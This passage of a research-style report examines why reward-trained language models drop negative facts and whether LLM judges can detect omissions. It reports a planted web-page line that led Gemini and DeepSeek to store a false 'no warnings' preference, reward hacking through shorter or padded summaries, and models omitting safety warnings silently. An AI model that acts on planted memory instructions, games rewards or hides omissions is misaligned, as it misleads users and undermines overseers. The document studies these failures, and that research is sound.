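| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4 | 14 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4 | 12 | 5 |

For the planted note, the user asked for a summary of a web page. The page contained a line telling AI assistants to remember that this user wanted very short answers and no warnings. Gemini and DeepSeek saved this as the user's preference every time. Gemini later answered the generator question with "Under an eave or awning." This answer contains no false claim about carbon monoxide, but it omits the warning.

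Between 78% and 96% of the omissions under the stated preference were silent, meaning the answer didn't say it had left anything out. Scoring silence separately from omission makes sense because a model can improve on one and not the other. In a harder test, the notes described an anxious user who preferred brevity, and the question also asked for a simple answer. When Cahyono told the models to say if they had left out details, Gemini's rate of silent omission fell from 54% to 5%, but the share of its answers with a missing item fell only from 68% to 58%. Having the model first list what the user must know reduced that share to 44%.

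Cahyono trained no models, so training on a new reward did not cause these omissions. If a policy trained on sentiment missed a critical item in 16% of its answers, that would therefore count against the reward only if the reference model missed one less often. The companies behind the models had presumably used reward training earlier, so the neutral rates don't show how a model without it would behave.

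The study has no positive facts to compare with the critical ones, so it can't be used to measure a polarity gap. Its items are also less certain than the precise percentages suggest. Models wrote and checked them, and the only human reviewer, Cahyono, is not an expert in the subjects covered. The judges agreed reasonably well on whether an item was present (Cohen's kappa was 0.63), but poorly on whether the answer signalled a gap (0.25). When a language model played the user and made a plan from each answer, about 20% of its plans were harmful or uninformed, both with neutral notes and with the planted note. Cahyono suggests that the model filled the gaps from its own knowledge, which human readers may not be able to do.

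### Linking the loss to the reward

If the polarity gap grows, the trained policy is keeping fewer negative facts relative to positive ones. Several controls help establish whether the reward's preference for positive text caused this.

Longer texts have room for more facts, so output length needs to be controlled first. When Jafari and colleagues tested six models on questions about many topics, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made the most claims and had the highest recall (44.4%) but the lowest precision (28.6%). The simplest control is to give the reference model and the trained policy the same word limit and check that they use about the same number of words. In the invented example, the policy kept slightly more positive facts than before, so shorter summaries alone couldn't explain the loss of negative facts.

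It is best to report results both with and without this control. In Cahyono's study, notes about the user's preferences or anxieties raised the share of answers that missed a critical item by 14 percentage points, but only by 3 points among answers of equal length. Most of the increase came from shorter answers, and the models cut optional items more heavily than critical ones. But a reader who gets a five-word answer still misses the warning. If a reward makes summaries shorter, and the shorter summaries leave out the bedbugs, the reward caused the omission by shortening the summaries.

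Measuring the gap at several checkpoints (copies of the policy saved during training) shows whether it widens as the reward rises. If the gap jumps in the first few updates and then stays level while the reward keeps climbing, the cause may be something else, such as a change of format. Repeating the run with different random seeds reduces the risk of drawing conclusions from one unusual policy.

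Varying the KL weight allows a more exact test. In the simple two-option case, the factor on the odds of omission is exp(Δr/β). In the invented example, the odds of omitting a negative fact rose from 0.42/0.58 to 0.69/0.31, a factor of about 3.1. Halving β should square this factor, and doubling β should reduce it to its square root. Reversing the sign of the reward should turn it upside down, so that negative facts become more common than they were in the reference model. If the facts of each polarity all behave alike and training reaches the optimum, the formula predicts these results:

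| Run | Positive facts kept | Negative facts kept | Polarity gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | 60 | 58 | 2 |
| Twice the original β | 61 | 44 | 17 |
| Original β | 62 | 31 | 31 |
| Half the original β | 64 | 13 | 51 |
| Original β, reward reversed | 58 | 81 | −23 |

Real facts don't all behave alike, so the exact numbers matter less than their order. If the gap didn't shrink as β grew, something other than the reward would probably be involved, or the experiment would contain an error. The results of Krasitskii and colleagues looked suspicious on this check because their summaries moved further from the reference model's tone as β increased.

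The reversed run separates the reward's polarity from other effects of training. Suppose complaints take more words to explain than compliments, and training makes the policy favour short sentences. Negative facts would then disappear whether the reward favoured positive or negative text. If the reward's polarity is responsible, the reversed run should bring complaints back and drop compliments. With a log-odds reward, changing the sign is the same as rewarding the label "negative". With other forms, such as a log-probability, it's better to reward the probability of "negative", because changing the sign can produce a reward with no upper limit.

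Training a policy on an unrelated reward for the same number of updates would show how much content it loses through training in general. In a similar control by Cahyono, adding three irrelevant lines to Gemini's notes raised the share of answers with a missing item from 16% to 28%. Without that control, a researcher studying notes about anxious users would have attributed the whole increase in omissions to the description of the user.

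The order of facts in the source can also affect which ones are dropped. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, found that summaries resembled the beginning of the source slightly more than the middle or end. If guests tend to start with praise and finish with complaints, a policy that learns to rely more on the beginning will drop complaints because of their position. To test for this, one can shuffle the facts in the source and give both models the same shuffled version.

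### What cheaper measures miss

Counting facts takes a lot of work, and many studies measure the tone of the text instead. Average sentiment rises if the policy omits the bedbugs, but it also rises if the policy describes them as "small housekeeping concerns" or mentions them plainly and calls the location "wonderful". Sentiment variance can't separate omission from softening either.

A better method is to measure the distance between each summary's sentiment and its source's, as *Polarity Calibration for Opinion Summarization* (2024) does. But a summary can match the overall tone of the reviews and still leave out the most serious complaint. If it replaced the complaint about the bedbugs with two about the slow lift, its sentiment score might hardly change.

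Precision has a different weakness, because it measures only the claims a text includes. If all the remaining claims are true, precision stays at 100% after a true claim is removed. If some are false, removing a true claim lowers precision slightly, but the score doesn't show which fact is missing. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical answers, scores harm from omissions separately from harm from included content. GPT-5.2 averaged 1.13 for omissions and 0.09 for harmful content, so checking only its statements would have missed most of the problem.

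In a 2025 study, Alessa and colleagues measured how often summaries changed the tone of their sources. GPT-3.5-turbo, two Llama 3 models and Phi-3-mini summarised 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews, and GPT-4o-mini labelled each source and its summary as positive, neutral or negative. The label changed in 21.86% of cases on average. The tested models all date from 2023 or 2024, so this rate may not hold for current models.

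For the Amazon reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, which occurred in 6.2% to 7.4% of summaries for three of the models and 21.2% for Phi-3-mini. Changes from negative to neutral occurred in 2.8% to 6.9%. At first sight, the models seem to have played down praise more than criticism, which is the opposite of what happened in the cheerful hotel summary.

These percentages are shares of all the reviews, however, so they depend on how many of the original reviews were positive. With GPT-3.5-turbo, 7.6% of summaries moved away from a positive label and 5.3% moved away from a negative one. If 700 of the 1,000 reviews were positive and 150 were negative, the model would have changed the label of 11% of the positive reviews and 35% of the negative ones. The study doesn't give the numbers of positive and negative reviews needed to calculate the actual rates.

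The labels also don't show which facts the models left out. In one published example, the label changes from neutral for a customer's review of a Samsung tablet to negative for the summary. The summary leaves out praise for the tablet's price, speed and light weight, but also a complaint about the speakers. A count of facts would have shown that both positive and negative content was lost.

A measure like this can favor the wrong remedy. Alessa and colleagues tried making words with negative associations less likely during generation. This reduced label changes on the Amazon reviews from 14.5% to 13.6% for one Llama model, the best result among the main remedies they compared for that model. But the remedy is hard to recommend without knowing whether the summaries still contained the complaints.

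The same uncertainty affects a much larger study of recent products. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, collected 41,331 summaries of news articles from Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet. On average, 34.8% of negative articles received more neutral summaries, while 8.8% of neutral articles received more negative ones. The researchers count reduced negativity as a desirable change, which is reasonable only if the browsers removed loaded language rather than the bad news itself. Their accuracy figure of 82.8% doesn't show which was removed, because it covers only sentences that appear in the summaries.

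Framing labels combine even more kinds of change. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) introduces FIFO, a benchmark built from 15,499 summaries of BBC articles, generated by 27 systems. The systems are old, ranging from GPT-2 and BART, released in 2019, to models available by 2024. A vote among three GPT models decided whether each summary was "framed", meaning it presented the story through a particular interpretation. A summary could get this label for omitting or emphasising facts, using loaded words, or assigning blame.

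An expert also labelled 320 of the summaries and agreed fairly well with the models' labels (Cohen's kappa was 0.616). Pastorino and Moosavi used the expert's labels to correct the framing rates for the models' labelling errors. They found that several large models framed the news more often than the people who wrote the original summaries. In health and science, human writers framed 31% of their summaries, and many of the larger models had higher rates.

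A higher framing rate doesn't mean a system hides bad news. In one of the published examples, the human summary reports a study that found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat in South African burgers and sausages. The system's summary is labelled as framed because it describes a growing scandal over meat products. It leaves out the study and the kinds of meat but makes the story sound worse.

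## Can an automatic judge notice what is missing?

An LLM judge usually fails to detect a missing fact when asked whether a text is complete. It does better if it first lists the facts in the source and then looks for each one in the text, but even this method caught little more than a third of the flawed texts in the best test so far.

Developers use automatic judges both to evaluate trained policies and to supply the reward during training, so a judge that can't detect omissions causes problems in both. If it can't detect that a cheerful hotel summary leaves out the hotel's bedbugs, it will pass the summary in evaluation. During training, it will give the same completeness score whether or not the summary mentions them, so it won't offset a preference for pleasant text elsewhere in the reward.

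### Finding deleted lines

The simplest test shows a model a text and a copy with parts deleted. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) deleted about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and code changes. They gave 14 language models both versions and asked which lines were missing. The score was F1, which is high only if a model lists most of the deleted lines and few others. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on, averaged 71.2%, and most of the others scored below 50%. A short program that compares the two texts line by line would get everything right.

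Three of the models also did the reverse task, finding lines that the researchers had inserted (scores are F1, in per cent):

| Model | Poems, inserted | Poems, deleted | Code, inserted | Code, deleted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99.5 | 73.5 | 97.1 | 35.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 99.5 | 30.2 | 92.1 | 31.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.5 | 32.8 | 86.2 | 29.0 |

Scores were on average 56.9 percentage points lower for deletions than for insertions. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the inserted lines were about Harry Potter and the instructions said so. Lines of verse inserted into other verse would have been harder to find.

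Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the step in which a transformer (the type of network behind these models) weighs the earlier tokens to compute the next one. Each earlier token supplies a vector, called a key, that helps determine its weight. A deleted line has no tokens, so it supplies no keys for attention to use. To test this explanation, they put a marker reading "missing line" at every gap. Average scores rose from 66.9% to 83.3% for Claude, from 35.5% to 52.1% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 40.2% to 62.1% for Llama.

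The result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a marker also shows where each deletion is, which would make the task easier for a person too. Markers don't work as a remedy, since nobody can mark the gaps in a summary without already knowing what is missing.

These models date from early 2025, and newer ones may well be better at comparing lines. But a hotel summary rewords the reviews, so a judge has to compare meanings, which is harder than comparing lines.

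### Clinical notes with one fact removed

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, from August 2026, tested whether automatic judges can do the harder task of noticing omissions. It used notes from AI scribes, programs that listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's note. In three earlier audits, omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors in such notes. The lead author, Sebastian Fox, works for Composo, which builds evaluation tools, and the study recommends a method that he and his colleagues designed.

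The researchers first needed notes with nothing missing. Doctors' own notes from two public datasets would not do, because all 98 that they audited differed from the transcript in at least one way that mattered, and the average was 7 to 11 such differences per note. They therefore built the test notes in four steps:

1. A language model listed the facts in each transcript, with a quotation to support each one, without seeing any note. Three further model calls checked the list.
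2. A model corrected the doctor's note against the transcript and the list. The result is the "clean" note.
3. The researchers located every place where the clean note stated a chosen fact, then deleted either all of these statements or only the main one.
4. A panel of models from different developers checked that each edit had worked and that the note still read naturally.

Removing a fact completely was difficult. Almost a third of the facts appeared in more than one place, and the panel rejected 55 of the 126 attempts at complete removal. The final test set has 293 notes with an omission, 202 with an added or altered statement, and 112 clean notes. Of the 293 notes with an omission, 150 no longer contain the fact at all, 86 retain a fragment of it, and 57 still state it somewhere else.

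The researchers then compared eight judges, each of which read the transcript and one note. The judges cover every combination of three choices: whether to check only that the note is accurate or also that it is complete, whether to give a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and whether to ask once or combine eight answers. The main measure, paired discrimination, is how often a judge scores a flawed note below its clean version. Ties count as half, and guessing gives 0.5.

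The eight judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. Even when the fact was missing entirely, the best judge scored only 0.69.

In practice a judge has no clean version to compare with, and the judges did worse on single notes. Among those that gave scores, the best flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the clean ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The yes-or-no judges that checked completeness flagged just over 40% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the clean ones.

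All of these judges used one GPT model with reasoning switched off. When the researchers tried two of the designs on a Gemini model, both still scored lower on omissions (0.55 and 0.68) than on added or altered content (0.95 and 0.96). However, one of the two flagged about 20% of the flawed notes with under 4% false alarms, so performance on single notes depends on the model.

Human reviewers may not have the same weakness. In an earlier experiment that the study cites, doctors checking AI-drafted messages to patients caught planted omissions about as often as planted factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. This is only weak evidence because the task was different.

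### Rewording, voting and prompt search

The obvious fixes barely helped. On average, telling the judge to check for completeness raised its discrimination on omissions by 0.05, asking for a score instead of a yes-or-no answer raised it by another 0.05, and combining eight answers raised it by 0.04.

Composo's own judge came with an instruction not to count omissions as errors. Deleting that line lowered its discrimination from 0.518 to 0.505, while telling the judge to report omissions raised it to 0.556. With the added instruction, the judge flagged 26% of flawed notes, up from 13%, without raising more false alarms, though it still flagged 12% of the clean notes.

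The researchers also tried GEPA, which uses a language model to review a judge's mistakes and rewrite the judge's prompt. The rewritten prompt raised the score of the best of the eight judges by 0.004 on consultations that GEPA had not used.

These searches ran every candidate prompt without reasoning and with a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer, which the researchers only later recognized as a handicap. One prompt that GEPA produced had the judge list the facts in the transcript and check them one at a time, which takes more than 1,024 tokens. With reasoning on and a limit of 12,000 tokens, a judge using the same prompt found more omissions than any other judge in the study at a usable rate of false alarms.

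### Listing the facts first

A judge asked "Is anything missing?" has nothing specific to look for. Enumerate-then-check fixes this by listing the facts the text should contain and asking about each one, for example "Does the note record the allergy to clindamycin?" The fact count used to measure the polarity gap works in much the same way.

The study has two versions of the judge. The first is a pipeline of separate model calls. One call lists about 39 facts from the transcript without seeing the note, another removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest by severity, and further calls check whether the note contains each fact. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent. The second version, the GEPA prompt, does everything in a single call and returns a score out of 10. It flags a note if at least two of three runs score it below 10.

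| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notes with an omission that it flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission that it flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Clean notes that it flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| What a flag contains | The missing fact, its severity and a quotation | A score below 10 |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |

The single prompt finds more omissions at about a tenth of the cost, but it raises more false alarms and doesn't identify the missing fact. Only the pipeline would be useful for measuring the polarity gap, because a score of 9 from the single prompt doesn't show whether the summary dropped a compliment or a complaint. The pipeline still needs a second judge for added or altered content, where its discrimination was only 0.66, because an invented statement doesn't make any listed fact disappear.

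The list accounts for only part of the improvement. On a subset of the notes, giving an ordinary judge the pipeline's list but still asking for one overall score raised discrimination on omissions from 0.570 to 0.634. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.786.

How the pipeline combines its verdicts also affects how many omissions it catches. Clean notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average and notes with an omission 92.9%, because one missing fact out of 38 barely changes a note's share. With false alarms held at 2.1%, a cut-off on this share caught 7.6% of the notes with an omission, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% using the same verdicts. A reward based on this share would also change little. If a summary covered one fewer of 38 facts because it left out the bedbugs, the policy's reward would fall by 1/38, or 0.026 points.

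A developer could instead subtract a penalty whenever the judge flags a summary. An omission then reduces the policy's reward, on average, by the penalty multiplied by the difference between the two flag rates. In the earlier example, leaving out the bedbugs gained 2 points of sentiment reward. At the rates in the clinical study, cancelling that gain would take a penalty of about 9 points per flag with the pipeline and 6.5 with the single prompt. With the best of the eight ordinary judges it would take about 111, if any penalty worked. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the policy's omissions are as easy to catch as the planted ones, whereas a policy in training would drift towards omissions that the judge misses.

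Some of the pipeline's success could come from its similarity to how the researchers built the test, since both start by listing facts from the transcript. The study's best evidence against this is that a cruder checking method, which used different prompts and a different model to extract the facts, reached 0.801 on the same subset. Fox, a doctor, also compared the pipeline with the best ordinary judge on ten notes where they disagreed. Fox sided with the pipeline every time without knowing which verdict came from which system, but this is weaker evidence than the same result from another doctor would be.

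The error rates did not carry over to real notes. In a set of 261 notes from three commercial scribes, the pipeline flagged 22.4% of the notes in which an earlier review had found no fault, and the single prompt flagged 44.2%. The review probably missed omissions in some of these notes, so the true false-alarm rates may be lower. After the researchers reset its threshold, the single prompt caught 32.2% of the faulty notes with 5.2% false alarms. Anyone using such a judge on hotel summaries would have to reset its threshold on those summaries.

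### Facts that survive somewhere else

Both versions fail when a fact is missing from one place in the note but appears in another, because they check whether the fact appears anywhere in the note. Of the 57 notes of this kind, the pipeline flagged none and the single prompt flagged four, or 7%, about the same rate as on clean notes.

In 55 of the 61 such notes that the researchers built, the surviving statement was under a different heading from the deleted one. A doctor who reads only the examination findings would miss a finding that now appears only in the treatment plan, even though one could argue that the judge is right and nothing has been omitted.

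The hotel summary could go wrong in the same way. Suppose its section on rooms praises the beds, and its last section, on hotel policies, mentions that refunds for bedbugs take 30 days. The summary would pass a check for bedbugs, though many readers would never get that far. A text generator rewarded through such a check could keep its full score while moving complaints to where few people read them. The researchers suggest checking each section separately but have not yet tried it.

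### Is the list complete?

Enumerate-then-check can't find an omission if the fact is also missing from the list. The clinical study tested for such gaps with 30 consultations that the researchers had written themselves, each with a list of facts. The model produced new lists from the transcripts alone. Three of the new lists failed the quality checks, and the other 27 contained 646 of the 650 facts on the original lists (99.4%).

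That is probably close to a best case. The researchers wrote the conversations and the lists together, so the facts may have been easier to pick out than in ordinary speech. With real recordings, 19 of the first 57 lists had serious faults that one round of revision could not fix, often because the model had turned garbled audio into confident statements. Changes to the prompt, the input and the rules for discarding items reduced the number to four.

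*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a much less favourable picture of models' ability to make lists. It tested models on writing answer keys, meaning complete lists of the acceptable answers to a question. In one task, the model had to list every word with a given meaning. The keys contained from 23% of the valid words for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 58% for the largest.

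In the clinical study, the model only has to pick out facts that are all in the transcript. In the synonym task, it has to recall the answers from memory, and nothing in the prompt indicates when the list is complete. Listing the complaints in a set of hotel reviews is more like the clinical task, while listing everything a safe answer about petrol generators should mention, with no source to consult, is more like the synonym task.

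Models can miss answers even when the prompt contains them. In another of Chen and colleagues' tasks, the model saw 15 words and had to list those that satisfied a simple rule, such as containing a double letter. The Qwen2.5 models had F1 scores between 0.26 and 0.48 (where 1 is perfect) when they listed the words, but between 0.60 and 0.77 when they judged one word at a time. Reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score on this task from 0.67 to 0.98.

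The scoring also differs, because F1 counts every unwanted entry as an error while the clinical recovery rate ignores extra facts. The model's lists averaged 42 facts, against 24 on the originals, and if each extra fact counted as an error, the clinical F1 would be only about 0.72. Most of the extras were presumably true, and some were facts that the human writers had overlooked, but a long list can also cause false alarms. The cruder checking recipe listed about 62 facts per consultation and flagged any note that didn't fully cover them, including 98.7% of the clean notes.

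Asking a second model whether the list is complete brings back the original problem, because that model must also notice what is missing. Chen and colleagues planted errors in answer keys for the word-rule task and had models review them. After subtracting false alarms on intact keys, the models caught 30% of the wrong entries and 9% of the missing ones, and the rate for missing entries was not clearly above zero. It is safer to have people list the facts for a sample of sources and count how many of those facts the model also found.

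An answer key that omits valid answers does harm when it is used as a reward. Chen and colleagues rewarded some policies for matching a model-written key and others for matching the reference key. On a synonym task, the policies trained on the model-written key were 18.5 percentage points less accurate, though the reference dictionary itself lacks some valid words. On a task with an exact set of answers, where the model-written key contained 93% of them, they were 1.9 points less accurate.

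### Good news and bad news

Neither the clinical study nor *AbsenceBench* compared omissions of positive and negative facts, so it is unknown whether judges miss one kind more often. The clinical study graded facts by severity, and its best ordinary judge did better on critical omissions (0.68) than on less serious ones (0.57 to 0.59). But critical facts can also be positive. For example, a patient's statement that they have no chest pain is good news and can be critical to a diagnosis.

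If the judge's error rate differed between missing complaints and missing compliments, the difference would distort measurements of a trained policy. In the invented example from the previous section, the polarity gap grew by 29 points during training. If the judge wrongly marked 40% of the missing complaints as present, but only 10% of the missing compliments, the measured growth would be 18 points.

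Researchers could test for this by taking a complete summary and making two copies, one without a complaint and one without an equally important compliment, then comparing how often a judge flags each. A judge that gives one overall score could produce misleading results if it scores cheerful text higher. Removing the complaint makes the tone more pleasant and could raise the score, while removing the compliment could lower it. The judge would then seem to detect missing compliments when it was only responding to the tone. Adding pairs of summaries that state the same facts in warmer and cooler words would show how much of the score depends on tone alone.

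## Does rewarding factual accuracy keep negative facts in?

A reward for factual accuracy makes a policy less likely to misstate negative facts, but it doesn't by itself make the policy more likely to include them. To keep them in, the reward also has to be higher for answers that include them, and policies can exploit this by padding their answers.

### Mentioning, omitting and denying

The earlier calculations gave the policy two options, mentioning the bedbugs or leaving them out. It could also deny that there are any. Suppose the reference model mentions the bedbugs in 80% of its summaries, omits them in 19% and denies them in 1%. The sentiment rewards are 0, 2 and 3, and β is 1. The earlier formula for the optimal policy then gives the trained shares in the last two rows:

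| | Mention | Omit | Deny |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| Sentiment reward | 33% | 58% | 8% |
| Sentiment reward, minus 4 points for a false statement | 36% | 64% | 0.2% |

Denial gets the highest reward, but it stays much rarer than omission because the reference model almost never writes it. The penalty for false statements nearly eliminates denial. Most of its share then goes to omission, which rises from 58% to 64%. The ratio of omission to mention stays the same because the penalty affects neither of these accurate summaries.

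A fact-checker that makes mistakes can increase omission further. If it wrongly rejects the sentence about bedbugs one time in ten, mentioning them lowers the reward by 0.4 points on average, and the omission rate reaches 72%. Every extra claim might be wrongly rejected, so a strict checker favors a policy that makes fewer claims.

### Entailment rewards and shorter summaries

In an early experiment, summaries got shorter when models were trained with a factuality reward. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, trained models to summarise BBC articles in one sentence. The reward was a classifier's log-probability that the article entails the summary, meaning that everything in the summary follows from the article. They gave this reward a weight of 1 − α and the KL penalty a weight of α, so an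 α of 0.1 corresponds to a β of about 0.11, and an α of 0.2 to a β of 0.25.

With α = 0.1, the share of the largest model's summaries that the classifier accepted rose from 64% to 95%, while their average length fell from 21.7 to 17.7 tokens. With α = 0.2, the share reached 83% and the length fell only to 20.1 tokens. Roit and colleagues concluded that the policy learned to mention fewer details to avoid inconsistencies. The smallest model's summaries ended up half as long as the human-written ones, which they described as reward hacking.

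They also examined 60 summaries for which the classifier's verdict changed during training, mostly from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them, the policy had dropped a detail such as a place, a time or a reason. One summary first reported that two people had been arrested "on suspicion of manslaughter" after a boy died at a water park. The later version reported only the arrests, which looks like the loss of a serious negative fact. It also changed the boy's age from three to four, so it is unclear which change affected the verdict.

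Many of the dropped details probably should have been dropped. The models had learned to summarise from the articles' opening sentences, which often contain information that the rest of the article doesn't repeat. Human raters found only 24% of those opening sentences fully supported by the remaining text. They also preferred the new summaries in other respects, judging 78% of them satisfactory on salience, compared with 62% before reinforcement learning. The shorter summaries may therefore have left out more invented details than true ones, but Roit and colleagues didn't count the true ones that were lost.

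### Counting supported claims

A reward can also check each claim separately. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give long answers to factual questions. A program called VeriScore extracted the checkable claims from each answer and looked for evidence in web search results. If T is the number of claims and F the number that the evidence supports, the reward is

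F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · B

The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator so that an answer without claims doesn't cause a division by zero. The second rewards detail. In the third, which rewards relevance, B is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model and 0 otherwise. Chen and colleagues trained policies on several combinations:

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
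| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the policy's answer to the original model's. In the rows that include relevance, μ was 0.1.

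Chen and colleagues warn that a pure precision reward can lead to short answers, because stating one correct fact is much easier than stating fifty. Yet in this experiment, training on the precision term alone increased the number of supported claims, partly because the extra 1 in the denominator slightly favours longer answers when precision is equal. An answer with one true claim scores 1/2, while one with ten true claims scores 10/11.

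The more familiar loss of detail appeared in an earlier training stage. The model wrote ten answers to each question and was trained to imitate the most precise one. Precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5 per answer. This stage also taught the model to reason before answering, which could account for some of the change.

Under the precision-only and precision-and-detail rewards, the policy scored well by adding true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Adding the detail term made the problem worse. Adding a relevance term instead brought the win rate above 50%.

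In the hotel example, a summary with two true claims scores 2/3 on the precision term, and a third true claim raises this to 3/4. The increase is the same whether the third claim is about bedbugs or the swimming pool. A policy that also earns a sentiment reward would score higher by mentioning the pool. The relevance judge might penalize the omission of the bedbugs, but it had no source document to compare the answer with.

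Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tried to reproduce this method and four others. With about a tenth of the original training, precision on biographies rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%, and supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9 per answer. They caution that such a short run doesn't refute the original result. When they compared all five methods on one base model, 36% of this method's biographies contained supported but irrelevant claims. Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points across the methods that gave long answers.

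They also point to a weakness in how such studies measure recall. A common formula is min(1, F/K), where K is a fixed number of claims, often the median for the dataset. If K is 3, a hotel summary that praises the location, the staff and the breakfast has 100% recall even if it omits the bedbugs. The formula measures how much the summary contains, and would measure omission only if the claims had to match a list of facts from the reviews.

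Some factuality rewards give the policy points for declining to answer. KnowRL, another of the five methods, gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for not attempting an answer. A model with probability p of being right scores 3p − 1 on average by answering, so answering scores higher than declining only if p is above two thirds. The published model declined most questions in one test of short factual answers.

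### When accuracy competes with coverage

*From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of how a factuality reward affects coverage. For each question, two language models listed the points a good answer should contain, and a third merged their lists into a rubric of required and optional points. Required points make up 80% of the coverage score, and optional points count only once the answer covers every required one.

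The factuality reward was 1 if every sentence in the answer was supported and 0 otherwise. This strongly favours short answers. If each sentence independently has a 95% chance of being supported, an answer with 6 sentences earns the reward 74% of the time and one with 12 sentences only 54% of the time.

These are the results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model:

| Reward | Fully supported answers | Rubric coverage | Claims per answer |
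| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 |
| Support only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 |
| Support, detail and relevance | 30.8% | 41.8% | 19.9 |
| Coverage only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 |
| Support, coverage and relevance | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 |

Training on support alone nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers but reduced coverage by about a quarter. In a second model, trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's outputs, coverage fell by more than half, from 36.4% to 16.3%. Early in some of that model's training runs, its answers became much shorter within a few updates.

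The third row uses a version of Chen and colleagues' reward with the all-or-nothing support term. It raised the number of claims from 16.0 to 19.9, but the answers included fewer of the points in the rubric, and coverage fell from 45.9% to 41.8%. A developer who only counted claims could have mistaken this change for an improvement.

Rewarding support and coverage together reduced the conflict. The last row of the table used weights of 0.5 for support, 0.4 for coverage and 0.1 for relevance, and both support and coverage were higher after training than before. For the DeepSeek model, an equal mix of support and coverage produced 49.9% fully supported answers and 45.7% coverage. Support was almost as high as with the support-only reward (51.2%), and coverage was nearly three times as high as with that reward.

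Wang and colleagues describe their main coverage figure as gated by grounding, which would normally mean that an answer with any unsupported sentence gets no credit for coverage. Average coverage could then never exceed the share of fully supported answers, but it does in most rows of the paper's results. The published figures must use a different calculation, probably coverage without the gate.

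The experiment also doesn't separately measure the omission of facts given in a source, because its average combines questions that came with a document and questions the model had to answer from memory. Wang and colleagues didn't separate favourable points from unfavourable ones, so the points the model stopped covering could have been favourable, unfavourable or neutral.

### Paying for missing information

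Developers can train a separate reward model to recognise incomplete answers. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) did this for questions about short sets of reference passages. Annotators marked irrelevant or repetitive text, incorrect facts and missing information in a model's answers. When information was missing, they also marked the sentences in the passages that contained it. Wu and colleagues then trained one reward model for each kind of fault and combined the three rewards in a weighted sum.

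The completeness model received the passages as well as the answer. It picked the more complete of two answers 70.9% of the time, while a reward model trained on overall preferences matched the annotators' choices only 57.2% of the time. Asking annotators specifically about missing information evidently gave a clearer signal, but the completeness model still misranked more than a quarter of the pairs.

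With only the completeness reward removed, the answers were concise and factual but left out relevant information. Their average length fell from 102 to 94, and their completeness score from 0.27 to 0.12. With only the relevance reward removed, the average length rose to 179 because the policy copied large parts of the passages. Its completeness score was 0.74, the highest of all.

Removing the factuality reward lowered completeness to −0.18, a larger drop than removing the completeness reward caused. The policy tended to answer directly without using the passages, so it invented facts and missed real ones. A factuality reward can therefore increase coverage if it makes the policy rely on the source, though it can reduce coverage if the easiest way to avoid errors is to write less.

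Those scores came from the reward models used in training, so they may overstate how well the policies perform. In a separate comparison, people judged the fully trained policy's answers against those of a policy trained on overall preferences. They found the fully trained policy's answer more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, and saw no difference in the remaining 71%.

### Combining precision and recall

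When the source is available, a reward can calculate recall from a list of its facts. Jhaveri, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, did this for notes about medical consultations. The listed facts came from the conversation, and the reward is 10 times the harmonic mean of precision and recall, known as F1:

10 · 2PR/(P + R)

where P is precision and R is recall. (The published formula also adds a tiny constant to the denominator.) In some experiments, any note with an F1 below 0.6 received a reward of 0.

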